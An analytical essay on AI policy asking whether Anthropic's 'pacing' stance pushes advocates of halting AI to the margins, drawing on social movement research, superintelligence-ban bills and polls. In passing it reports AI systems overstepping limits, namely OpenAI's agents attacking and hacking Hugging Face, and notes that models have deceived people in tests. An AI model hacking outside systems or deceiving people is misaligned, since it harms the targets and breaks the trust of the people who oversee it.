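The charge against Anthropic is that it grants some of what its critics want while treating people who want a halt as too extreme to negotiate with. Absorbing one's critics is commonly called "co-optation," but in Gamson's terms this charge is closer to preemption.

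Reformists have fared better than halt advocates, though. They have recognition and some concessions. METR's staff have worked inside Anthropic, and Amodei now proposes laws much like those that many reformists wanted. That is on the way to a full response, although most of it is still voluntary or only proposed. Halt advocates have neither recognition nor the long stop they want, so if their campaign ended today, it would count as a collapse. In their case, the charge of preemption holds only if Anthropic's concessions to reformists drew away people who would otherwise have supported a halt. Gamson's categories can't show whether that has happened.

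They also don't distinguish companies by motive, so a company that adopts a demand because it agrees with it goes in the same cell as one that adopts it to quieten its critics.

Gamson found that groups trying to displace a particular person in power almost never succeeded. Halt advocates aren't trying to replace anyone at Anthropic, but they want the company to give up its main line of work, which may be about as hard to grant.

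### Co-optation can change the company too

Philip Selznick had used "co-optation" in a broader sense a generation earlier, in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The book studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted farming in a poor part of the American South. He used the term to mean bringing outsiders into an organization's leadership or policymaking to ward off threats to it.

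Selznick distinguished formal co-optation, in which outsiders receive seats and titles and share responsibility for decisions but the organization keeps the power, from informal co-optation, in which the organization gives up some real power to people who could otherwise harm it. The TVA informally co-opted the region's agricultural colleges and their allies in the Farm Bureau, an organization of mostly better-off farmers. These groups protected the TVA from local opposition, and in return they gained so much influence over its farm programme that the TVA came into conflict with other New Deal agencies.

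By Selznick's distinction, Anthropic's embedded evaluators are an example of formal co-optation if they lend the company respectability but can't change anything. Anthropic has given up some power if they can publish unwelcome findings or delay a model. METR's experience falls between the two. It published the unwelcome finding that Anthropic was speeding up, but with much of its evidence redacted, and it had no authority to stop anything.

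Funders can also redirect a movement. In *The Price of Civil Rights*, the political scientist Megan Ming Francis asks why the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) turned after 1930 from campaigning against racial violence to fighting segregated education. She looks for the answer in the actions of its biggest funder, the Garland Fund, and calls this kind of influence "movement capture". The education campaign became one of the most celebrated in American history, so a captured movement can still achieve a great deal, though not necessarily its original goals.

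METR guarded against the most obvious form of capture by taking no payment from Anthropic. Employment can also lead to capture. It hasn't silenced Evan Hubinger or Samuel Marks, but their work at Anthropic is meant to make continued development safer, and a movement for a halt might have used their skills differently.

### Civil rights and the radical flank

The radical flank effect is the effect, good or bad, that a movement's radicals have on support for its moderates. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), a news site about activism, the effect is positive when an especially extreme group makes its more moderate allies look reasonable. It is negative when the public blames the whole movement for what its radicals do.

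The sociologist Herbert Haines named the effect and tested it in 1984 using the finances of seven large civil rights organizations. He tracked their income from outside supporters such as churches, unions, foundations and corporations, which Morgan (1990) calls "exogenous income" in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of Haines's later book. Haines found that outside funding for moderate organizations grew as Black radicals became more prominent, although many people believed the radicals had provoked a backlash that hurt the moderates. In the book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, he argued that the turmoil had been indispensable to Black progress.

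This evidence is suggestive but can't establish the cause. Donors may have given more because the moderates were winning, or because of the same conditions that produced the radicals. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, add that causation can run the other way, since a group may turn to radical tactics because its moderate rivals are getting all the attention.

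Who counts as radical also depends on the audience. Haines's *Radical Flank Effects* defines radicalism by how legitimate outsiders consider a group's aims, language and tactics. Grandy and Hiatt's *The Radical Flank Revisited* (2023) gives the example of the NAACP, whose lawsuits and lobbying once seemed radical but came to seem moderate after the Black Panthers began armed patrols. So a company can help make its critics look radical by how it describes them. Testori's *Do Words Matter* (2026) found that people's judgments of climate activists were associated with both the activists' tactics and the media's descriptions of them. Amodei's "quasi-religious" is a description that can make critics look radical, whether or not he intended that effect.

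### Radical tactics and radical aims

Most radical groups have both unusual aims and disruptive methods, so it's hard to tell from history which of the two affects the moderates. Simpson and colleagues separated them in two online experiments. Participants first read about an activist group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied independently. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

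The first experiment had 1,116 participants and concerned animal rights. The first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all human use of animals. Its members either held marches and teach-ins or blocked traffic, doused streets with blood and entrails, and in some cases advocated violence. The second experiment, for which the researchers preregistered their hypotheses, had 1,656 participants and concerned the climate. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its tactics were either peaceful or included damaging property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

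The table gives average support for the second, moderate group.

| What participants had read about the other group | Animal rights, out of 7 | Climate, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate aims, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Reading about radical tactics raised participants' support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69 to 73 in the second. Both gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. These participants also saw the moderates as less radical and identified with them more, and the researchers think this is why support rose. The effect was about the same for Republicans, Democrats and independents.

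Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. In the animal rights study, they led participants to identify more with the moderate group and changed how much support participants thought it had from others, but neither effect recurred in the climate study. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public treats actions as better evidence than mission statements, which groups write to make themselves look good.

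Most halt advocates belong in the third row of the table, because they have radical aims and lawful methods. Support for the moderates was slightly higher in that row than in the first in both experiments, but the differences are small enough to be chance. On this evidence, a lawful campaign for a halt does little to make pacing look moderate. This weakens both the hopeful argument that halt advocates help reformists just by asking for more and the suspicion that Anthropic gains much public support from their presence.

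Radical aims did reduce support for the radical groups themselves. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when its aims were radical and from 3.94 to 2.99 when its tactics were. If people reacted the same way to a halt, its advocates would lose support without helping anyone else. But both radical groups wanted to take away things that most people use every day. Most proposals for a halt would let people keep the AI they already have, so the public may find them less radical than a ban on meat or petrol.

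Other experiments differ on whether disruptive tactics reduce support for the wider cause. In three experiments reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that extreme tactics by animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protesters lowered support for the cause itself, because people identified less with the movement. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes studies by Nylund and colleagues of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Blockades and spray paint reflected badly on the activists who used them, but there was no evidence that they reduced support for the wider climate movement. Simpson and colleagues likewise found no harm to the broader cause.

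In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues tested how people responded to fake newspaper articles about protests, and the results were mixed. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in a British dispute over sustainable catering at a university. In an American dispute over fracking, it lowered support for the radicals instead, and people who sympathized with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics. The benefit to moderates therefore seems real but small, and it doesn't appear every time.

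The effect has also appeared outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, analysed surveys of 1,415 people from before and after the campaign. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, within two weeks. Researchers can't assign people at random to hear about a motorway protest, so something else may have changed their opinions. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* found that the group had won a lot of media coverage and had not turned the public or policymakers against net-zero policies, but that its effect on support for the climate movement was ambiguous.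 Just Stop Oil also used unlawful disruption, so its record is weak evidence about campaigners who lobby legislators and publish draft treaties.

### A company in the moderates' place

Radical flank research is about how a movement's radicals affect its own moderates. The charge against Anthropic differs mainly in that the company taking the moderate position is one the radicals want to stop. Civil rights radicals and moderates disagreed about a great deal, but both opposed segregation, so money for the moderates served at least part of what the radicals wanted. Halt advocates disagree about whether support for Anthropic serves any of their goals in a similar way. A coordinated pause would need outside inspection and ways of checking on rivals, so pacing could be a step towards one. It could also be a substitute for a pause that keeps development going.

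Simpson and colleagues think flank effects might reach groups in neighbouring movements, but they didn't test this, and a company is more distant from a movement than those groups are. None of the experiments described above used messages about AI. Researchers could test for the effect directly by showing people Amodei's case for pacing, with or without a call for a halt beside it, and then measuring support for both policies. They would also need a version in which the call comes from a company's own employees, since they may seem more credible than campaigners.

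Simpson and colleagues expect moderates who openly distance themselves from radicals to gain more from the contrast. Amodei distanced himself when he called the pessimists' arguments "gobbledygook". They expect the gain to shrink, or even become a loss, if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are the same. Trump's allies attempted this by trying to make Amodei the face of "doomerism". These predictions fit what each side has done, though nobody has shown that either attempt changed public opinion. The experiments' design also made contrast more likely, because participants read about one group right after the other.

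### Companies facing two kinds of activist

Baron and colleagues study a situation closer to Anthropic's, in which activists target companies. In their account, a cooperative activist offers a company expertise and an endorsement, while a confrontational one threatens to harm it. The threat makes the cooperative activist more valuable, because working with it partly protects the company from attack. They cite the Rainforest Action Network, whose protests at the office-supplies chain Staples made Greenpeace a more attractive partner.

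Their experiment is about internet privacy. Two firms, Adcom and Tracker, compete to work with a cooperative activist by offering to give up profits for the sake of stronger privacy protections. The activist can choose only one, and its endorsement is worth $20. A confrontational activist then attacks the other. If neither activist had a favourite, the model predicts that each firm would offer the value of the endorsement plus the harm it would avoid:

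offer = endorsement + threatened harm

Each firm would offer $50 ($20 + $30) under a threat of $30, and $65 if the threat rose to $45. The cooperative activist could therefore gain by helping to pay for a stronger attack, and about two-thirds of participants in that role did so.

The two firms differed in reputation. Adcom already had a basic privacy policy, which cost it $10 in profit, and its mission statement mentioned both privacy and profit. Tracker had no policy and cared only about profit. The researchers analysed responses from 837 people, each playing one role. They showed people playing the cooperative activist offers drawn at random from the same range for both firms, and 69% chose Adcom. People playing Adcom offered less than people playing Tracker, but Adcom still won more than half of the simulated games. When people playing the confrontational activist could set a different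 level of attack for each firm, they attacked Adcom less than Tracker.

A firm with a reputation for responsibility could therefore concede less to its critics and still be their preferred partner. This is the best experimental support for the idea that a firm benefits from positioning itself in the middle. Adcom would have had the same advantage if its managers cared deeply about privacy, so a firm doesn't have to be insincere to benefit.

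The favouritism was also fairly sensible. Participants were more likely to choose a firm if they expected a strong policy from it, and a record of protecting privacy is some reason to expect one. Adcom had also already given up $10, so a smaller new offer didn't necessarily leave its users with less protection overall. Reformists who prefer to work with Anthropic could defend that preference in the same way. But halt advocates haven't followed the pattern. ControlAI, Samin and Soares have aimed some of their most detailed criticism at Anthropic, and may judge it more harshly because it promises more.

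The model implies that reformists will get better terms from AI companies when a halt looks like a real threat. Anthropic's largest concessions did come while pressure to slow or halt AI was growing, but the attack by OpenAI's agents could also explain them.

Companies under this kind of pressure sometimes act together. The Rainforest Action Network targeted Citigroup for financing projects that threatened ecosystems and indigenous peoples. Citigroup and three other banks responded by founding the Equator Principles, a set of lending standards that 80 banks in 34 countries had adopted a decade later. In the White House Accord, competitors similarly agreed on common controls without a law. Such standards can spread good practice widely, as Amodei hopes the race to the top will. But the companies decide what the standards cover, and the accord doesn't cover the speed of AI development.

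The effect of radicals on regulators may depend on how much discretion the regulators have. Grandy and Hiatt studied 778 applications for American hydropower licences between 1987 and 2019. They counted protests as radical tactics and formal objections as moderate ones, and about 12% of the licences drew both. This combination made approval less likely when regulators had wide discretion, but helped the companies when the law gave regulators little.

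Grandy and Hiatt attribute the difference to accountability. Regulators with wide discretion must answer for their decisions, so protests threaten their reputation, and they can reduce that threat by conceding something to moderates. Regulators with little discretion can blame the politicians who wrote the law, and those politicians can dismiss everyone involved as extremists. By this measure, a peaceful demonstration outside an AI company would count as radical, so lawful halt advocates might influence a regulator even though radical aims alone had little effect in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues. The federal agency Amodei proposes could block models, but he wants it to follow a defined procedure. If the hydropower result applies to AI, the details of that procedure will affect how much halt advocates can help or hurt reformists.

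### The compromise effect

The compromise effect is about how people judge options, whereas movement research is mostly about how they judge groups. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) predicted that an option would become more popular when it was in the middle of a set, even if the option itself didn't change. He reasoned that people who are unsure which of two qualities matters more want a choice they can justify, and a middle option gives them some of both.

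In his first main study, 372 students chose among products such as televisions, calculators and mouthwash. One of the choices was between apartments.

| Apartment | Distance | Condition, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 11 miles | 90 |
| Second | 6 miles | 75 |
| Third, listed as unavailable | 1 mile | 60 |

When students saw only the first two apartments, 50% chose the second. When the list also included the third, which they couldn't choose, 66% chose the second. Across all the products, an option's share averaged 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle, and the increase was statistically significant in nine of eleven cases. Simonson also expected a stronger effect among students who thought they might have to defend their choices in class. A pilot study supported this, but the main study did not.

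The unavailable apartment resembles a halt as Amodei describes it, an option on the list that nobody can have. The third apartment drew students away from the first, at the opposite end. If the analogy holds, mentioning a halt makes pacing more attractive by drawing people away from full speed. Halt advocates who prefer pacing to full speed might welcome that. To draw people away from a halt, a company would need to remind them of the accelerationists, so that pacing looks like a compromise. Amodei usually mentions both extremes, which could make pacing more attractive relative to each.

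Real political choices may not work this way. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin examine a different but related phenomenon, the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. They argue that nearly all the evidence for it comes from highly stylized choices, such as televisions described only by a price and a score for picture quality. They knew of only five studies that had found it with more natural choices, and they couldn't replicate any of them. Simonson used the same kind of stylized choice to demonstrate the compromise effect, having students compare products on two simple scales, with the options spaced along a line. People with firm views on AI may still be susceptible to that effect, though. Liu and Trueblood let participants learn through experience which options they liked, and their results suggest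 that the surrounding options can influence people even when their preferences are stable.

AI policies can't all be ranked on a single scale either, and which one is in the middle depends on who lists the options. The two-way choice Basu described in Washington has no middle option. If the options were pacing, a conditional pause and MIRI's decades-long halt, the conditional pause would be in the middle. If the compromise effect works for policies at all, halt advocates could use it as easily as Anthropic can, by publicizing the longest halt alongside the shorter ones.

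## Whether halting AI has been pushed out of serious discussion

A company can push halting out of serious discussion only if people were seriously discussing it beforehand, and before 2023 few were. In December 2022, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) was still urging people who feared that AI would destroy humanity to treat not building it as "worthy of at least consideration". *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a blog essay, recalls a time when people who wanted to prevent human-level AI were mostly told that this was impossible. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, so the policy can't explain that earlier dismissal. But it might have helped to reduce the attention that a pause had gained from the Future of Life Institute's letter six months before. If it did, halting should have lost ground since 2023 in legislatures, in polls, in the press or among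 AI safety researchers.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

The idea of halting AI has gained ground in Congress, mostly because of Senator Bernie Sanders. On 25 March 2026 he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

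In support of the bill, Bernie Sanders's Senate office cited AI executives in its press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. According to the release, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. The release also quotes Amodei, who said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Only a month earlier, Amodei had written in an essay that even a substantial slowdown was untenable.

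Some Democrats objected to the moratorium. Senator John Fetterman called it "China First", according to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*. For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's call for AI chief executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". None embraced it and about half didn't reply, but almost nobody criticized it. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest when he said, "A pause is fine — but then what?" He was thinking about energy supply, though Amodei makes a similar objection to the 2023 letter. A politician who thought the idea absurd could have said so with little political risk, so the silence suggests that these candidates weren't sure what voters would eventually think.

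On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It has four main parts:

- It permanently bans superintelligence. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define this as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment.
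- It bans systems with certain "precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include being able to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions.
- It pauses the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release.
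- It requires the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence.

Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. But its definitions are so broad that a strict regulator could ban existing products, since models now on sale match people at many tasks and have deceived people in tests. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently, whereas the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement sets conditions for lifting the prohibition.

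Amodei gave his answer on CBS ten days before the unveiling, when Sanders and Casar had announced the bill but not published its text. Besides citing the loss of medical breakthroughs, he said, according to a transcript 龙 published in Chinese, that other countries, including authoritarian ones, would build the technology anyway, so he couldn't see a stable future in which nobody ever did. He also called the range of proposed laws extraordinarily wide, with SB 53, California's disclosure law, at one end and a bill to switch AI off at the other. That range leaves out having no law at all, and its mildest option, SB 53, is a law Anthropic endorsed.

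His point about cures has some force against the permanent ban, because the definition could cover the kind of AI he expects to find them. It has much less force against the temporary pause, which he didn't discuss separately. His point about other countries applies to both. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill would have the government seek such an agreement, but the domestic pause would take effect without one.

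The bill had not become law by early December. When Sanders and Casar unveiled it, the Associated Press said it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, in a story Fortune carried as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The bill's poor prospects are weak evidence that halting in particular is taboo, since the same Congress had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Congress also hasn't passed the testing law Amodei asked for in June. In November, according to the magazine Reason, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

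The reaction of the Alliance for Secure AI, a reformist group, may be more revealing. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs it, had called for an enforceable deal between the United States and China to "end the reckless competition". He said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit, but he didn't endorse their ban because he thought "a more measured approach is necessary". So an advocacy group, and not only a company, took a position between a ban and inaction. The bill's loose definitions would be reason enough for that position, regardless of what Anthropic had been saying.

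### Polls on speed, pauses and bans

Public opinion about the speed of AI hardly changed during 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that in February, 63% of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. In October, a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC found that 64% thought it was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Anthropic's June post about the option of a pause, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and Amodei's call to slow down all came between those polls. The two pollsters worded their questions differently, and 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, so the comparison could miss a small change. An Economist/YouGov survey in May found a higher share, 71%, saying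 "too fast", according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

In a longer series from Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since, most recently in June 2026. So the large shift came around the time of GPT-4 and the pause letter, before Anthropic had a scaling policy and three years before the Hugging Face attack.

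Some other measures have risen more recently. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 74% of adults thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. A poll by Gallup and Bentley University, reported by Semafor, found that nearly four in ten thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% the year before.

People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting it stopped, but most favour a pause when pollsters ask about one directly. The size of that majority depends heavily on the alternative. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* gives the full wording of a question from the summer of 2025, which described a proposal from "some experts" for a temporary pause, until stronger regulations were in place, on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks. In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked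 more than 1,300 likely voters about Sanders and Casar's plan, and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the results. For the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), pollsters had 1,007 likely voters choose between pairs of policies.

| Pollster and date | Proposal | Alternative | For the proposal | For the alternative, or opposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verasight, summer 2025 | Temporary pause until regulations are stronger | None offered | 67% | 16% |
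| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Temporary pause and permanent ban on superintelligence | None offered | 68% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban on systems more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

The last two rows come from the same survey. Nearly two-thirds chose a ban when the only alternative was no rules, but only a fifth did once they could choose mandatory standards. Similarly, the institute found that support for banning a local data centre was 57% when the alternative was one built without AI rules, and 38% when the alternative came with safeguards. These changes need not be a compromise effect, since the voters had been offered a better alternative.

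This is the best evidence that meeting reformist demands could weaken support for a halt. But the standards that drew so many people away from a ban were mandatory. In the same survey, voters preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Apart from state transparency laws, most of what the companies have adopted is voluntary. If voters knew that, many might go back to choosing the ban.

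The institute calls a ban and no regulation "the two extremes", so it built a middle option into its survey, which most people preferred. But in response to another of its questions, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that it can be controlled. Nobody can show that yet, so their answer, taken literally, means halting superintelligence for now. Many of these voters must also have chosen standards over a ban. A survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, found a similar overlap, with 73% favouring slow, heavily regulated development and 64% favouring an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe. People evidently don't separate regulating from halting as sharply as campaigners and companies do.

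The public seems closer to Amodei on whether to slow AI or stop it. CBS News reported in September, in *Will AI harm humans?*, that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. They may not care strongly about either. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Politicians therefore risk little by ignoring the majority who support a pause, which may explain the presidential hopefuls' silence better than any company's rhetoric does.

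Voters and politicians also differ about China. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Donald Trump, Fetterman and Amodei have all cited rivalry with China or other authoritarian states as a reason not to stop. According to Common Dreams, even 63% of Republican voters supported the plan for a pause and ban.

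### How journalists treat a halt

Reporters have often made the companies sound more favourable to halting than they were. In June, Fortune and others mistook Anthropic's post about the option of a pause for a call to pause. In September, Roll Call began its story on the superintelligence ban by describing "industry and government calls for a pause" on the most advanced AI. Ten days earlier, Amodei had said on television that the answer was to slow down, not to stop. Anyone who read only these stories would think the industry wanted a halt. The errors probably helped halt advocates more than accurate reporting would have.

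Other journalists made halting AI sound eccentric. Axios's August article called Sanders's position "neo-Luddite" and his pause "far-out". The same article gives a reason not to rely on such labels. When Sanders backed a moratorium on data centres in late 2025, most Democrats who were asked rejected it, but by the following August, candidates from both parties were proposing state-level pauses, and New York had passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centres.

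Two days after Amodei published his September essay, the technology columnist Parmy Olson (2026) argued in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, that it didn't go nearly far enough. She writes that embedding auditors in AI companies only postpones the problem. In her view, if Amodei really agreed with Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned, he would halt his most advanced research, above all on AI agents that can build their own successors. She concedes that completely stopping such research "sounds extreme", but cites as precedents the geneticists' moratorium of the 1970s, which the Future of Life Institute had also invoked, and the agreement of some countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, not to enrich uranium.

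Olson also answers the objection that a halt would ruin the companies. Many businesses would rather have small, cheap models than superintelligence, and are still working out how to use the models they have. She thinks Anthropic could be extremely valuable as a somewhat boring provider of existing technology. This reply is useful, but it is stronger if rivals stop too, because a company selling last year's model could lose its customers to one selling a better model at the same price.

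Her column counts against the strongest version of the charge, since a mainstream business columnist argued for halting self-improvement research and cited respectable precedents. But she also expected readers to find the idea extreme and felt she had to address that first.

### Disagreements among people who fear AI

Halting AI might also have lost support inside the AI safety community, because many of its members work for the companies or advise others to. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, continued to recommend that talented engineers join Anthropic after the company began selling models to businesses and the military. This could unintentionally weaken a movement for a halt. People who might have campaigned against frontier AI take jobs improving its safety, and then their salaries, their relationships with colleagues and their plans for doing good all depend on its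 development continuing.

Some critics within the community argue that Anthropic's founders were "moderate accelerationists" from the start. Dario Amodei co-led the team at OpenAI that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2020, he and several future Anthropic colleagues published research on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and parameters. The critics say this research showed the whole industry where to invest, and that founding a competitor then intensified the race. When told that somebody else would soon have done the same, they cite the journalist Karen Hao's reporting that neither Chinese companies nor the rest of Silicon Valley put comparable money into such models until ChatGPT appeared.

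That is a fair challenge to the idea that progress was inevitable in 2019. It applies less to the present, because many well-funded companies now build these models and would continue if Anthropic stopped. The critics are also judging the founders partly by results that were hard to foresee. But their label does show that what counts as the "middle" depends on the baseline. Compared with a world in which nobody had scaled these models so quickly, even a careful frontier company is on the accelerating side.

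In 2023, Leahy and Gabe complained that many people in AI safety kept their wish for a halt private. Three years later, some current employees of leading AI companies publicly backed a bill to ban superintelligence. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said in a statement quoted by Fortune that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought the present course would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

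Many more people supported Coxon's warning than endorsed a ban. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, agreed with Coxon and said that many people in the field think their own work could kill everyone, according to Common Dreams. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace "frankly terrifying" and wrote that no single company or country could solve the problem alone. Neither calls for a halt in the remarks Common Dreams quotes, and Wolfe's could equally support the coordinated pacing that Amodei wants.

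Reform-minded writers have also become fairly open about wanting a pause. Scott Alexander and Lifland both say they want one, although Alexander attacks unilateral stopping and Lifland welcomes much of Amodei's proposed law. They disagree with other halt advocates mostly about who should stop, when and for how long, and neither treats wanting a halt as fanatical.

### Who gets a hearing from government

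Anthropic probably has much better access to the executive branch than most of its critics. Amodei told CBS that the company talks every day with officials from the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the intelligence agencies, and shares as much of what it knows as it can. This is his own account, and it doesn't show what the officials thought of the information or who else they met.

Advocates of halting AI have been heard in Congress. On 16 September, Sanders hosted a briefing for senators with AI experts, and that week he also attended a conference on AI alongside Republicans including Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser. Few fringe causes get a briefing in the Capitol, though a briefing is still far from a vote.

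Trump is a bigger obstacle. That month he told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He had already rejected Anthropic's milder request to slow down, and the departments Anthropic talks to every day answer to him. If halting AI is outside serious discussion in the White House, so is slowing it down, and Anthropic's description of itself as moderate can't be the main reason for either.

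### Marginalization, warnings or events

Halting AI may have been marginalized, but the companies' warnings could also have made it more respectable. Events such as the Hugging Face attack may also have changed opinion regardless of what the companies said. All three explanations could be true, and each has some support.

Halting AI has gained ground since 2022, when people dismissed it as impossible, and this weakens the argument that it has been marginalized. It now has a bill in Congress, backers inside the companies and majority support in several polls. The argument for marginalization is that politicians and reformist groups are cautious and that few voters choose a ban when they can choose standards instead. Anthropic may have kept halting from gaining more ground, but nobody can observe that directly.

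Sanders's reasoning shows how the warnings can help halt advocates. He told reporters that if "the leaders acknowledge they are losing control", it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Amodei describes the danger to justify pacing, but a legislator can agree with him about the danger and still reject pacing as the remedy. Amodei's credibility as a moderate makes his warnings more useful to people who want to go further than he does.

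When Sanders announced the bill on 3 September, he referred to the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). But he had introduced his data-centre moratorium in March, months before the attack. There is also little sign that the attack changed public opinion on pausing. Support was 67% in Verasight's 2025 poll and 68% in the Data for Progress poll a year later, though the comparison is rough because the questions differ. The similar results suggest that the incidents gave politicians a reason to act on a view that many voters already held.

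It's hard to separate the effect of events on support for a halt from the effect of warnings, because the public learned about some of the most alarming incidents from the companies themselves. One way would be to ask the same people the same question about a halt before and after each event. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) has a panel that could do this. It interviewed the same 1,241 adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, with half of the second round finished by 28 June. A rise in support between the first round and late June would have followed Anthropic's post but preceded OpenAI's admission in July that its models had hacked another company. A rise that appeared only after that admission would suggest that the incident caused it.

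Pauses on building data centres, by comparison, gained support from candidates in both parties within a year, although AI companies had strong reasons to want them built. Voters worried about electricity bills and the effects on their own towns. In a Fox News poll cited by Axios, 70% opposed a data centre in their community. A call for a halt can therefore become respectable without the industry's help if people feel the harm locally. Training a more capable model gives no local community a similar reason to object, so advocates of halting AI may depend more on warnings from insiders.

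Neither comparison separates the effect of Anthropic's claim to be in the middle from the effect of the warnings that come with it, but an experiment could. Researchers would give some people one of Amodei's warnings as he wrote it, others the same warning without the passages rejecting the extremes, and a third group neither. They would then ask all three groups whether a halt deserves serious consideration. If the warning raised support for a halt and the rejection of the extremes lowered it, the two effects could cancel out, and ordinary polls would show almost no change.
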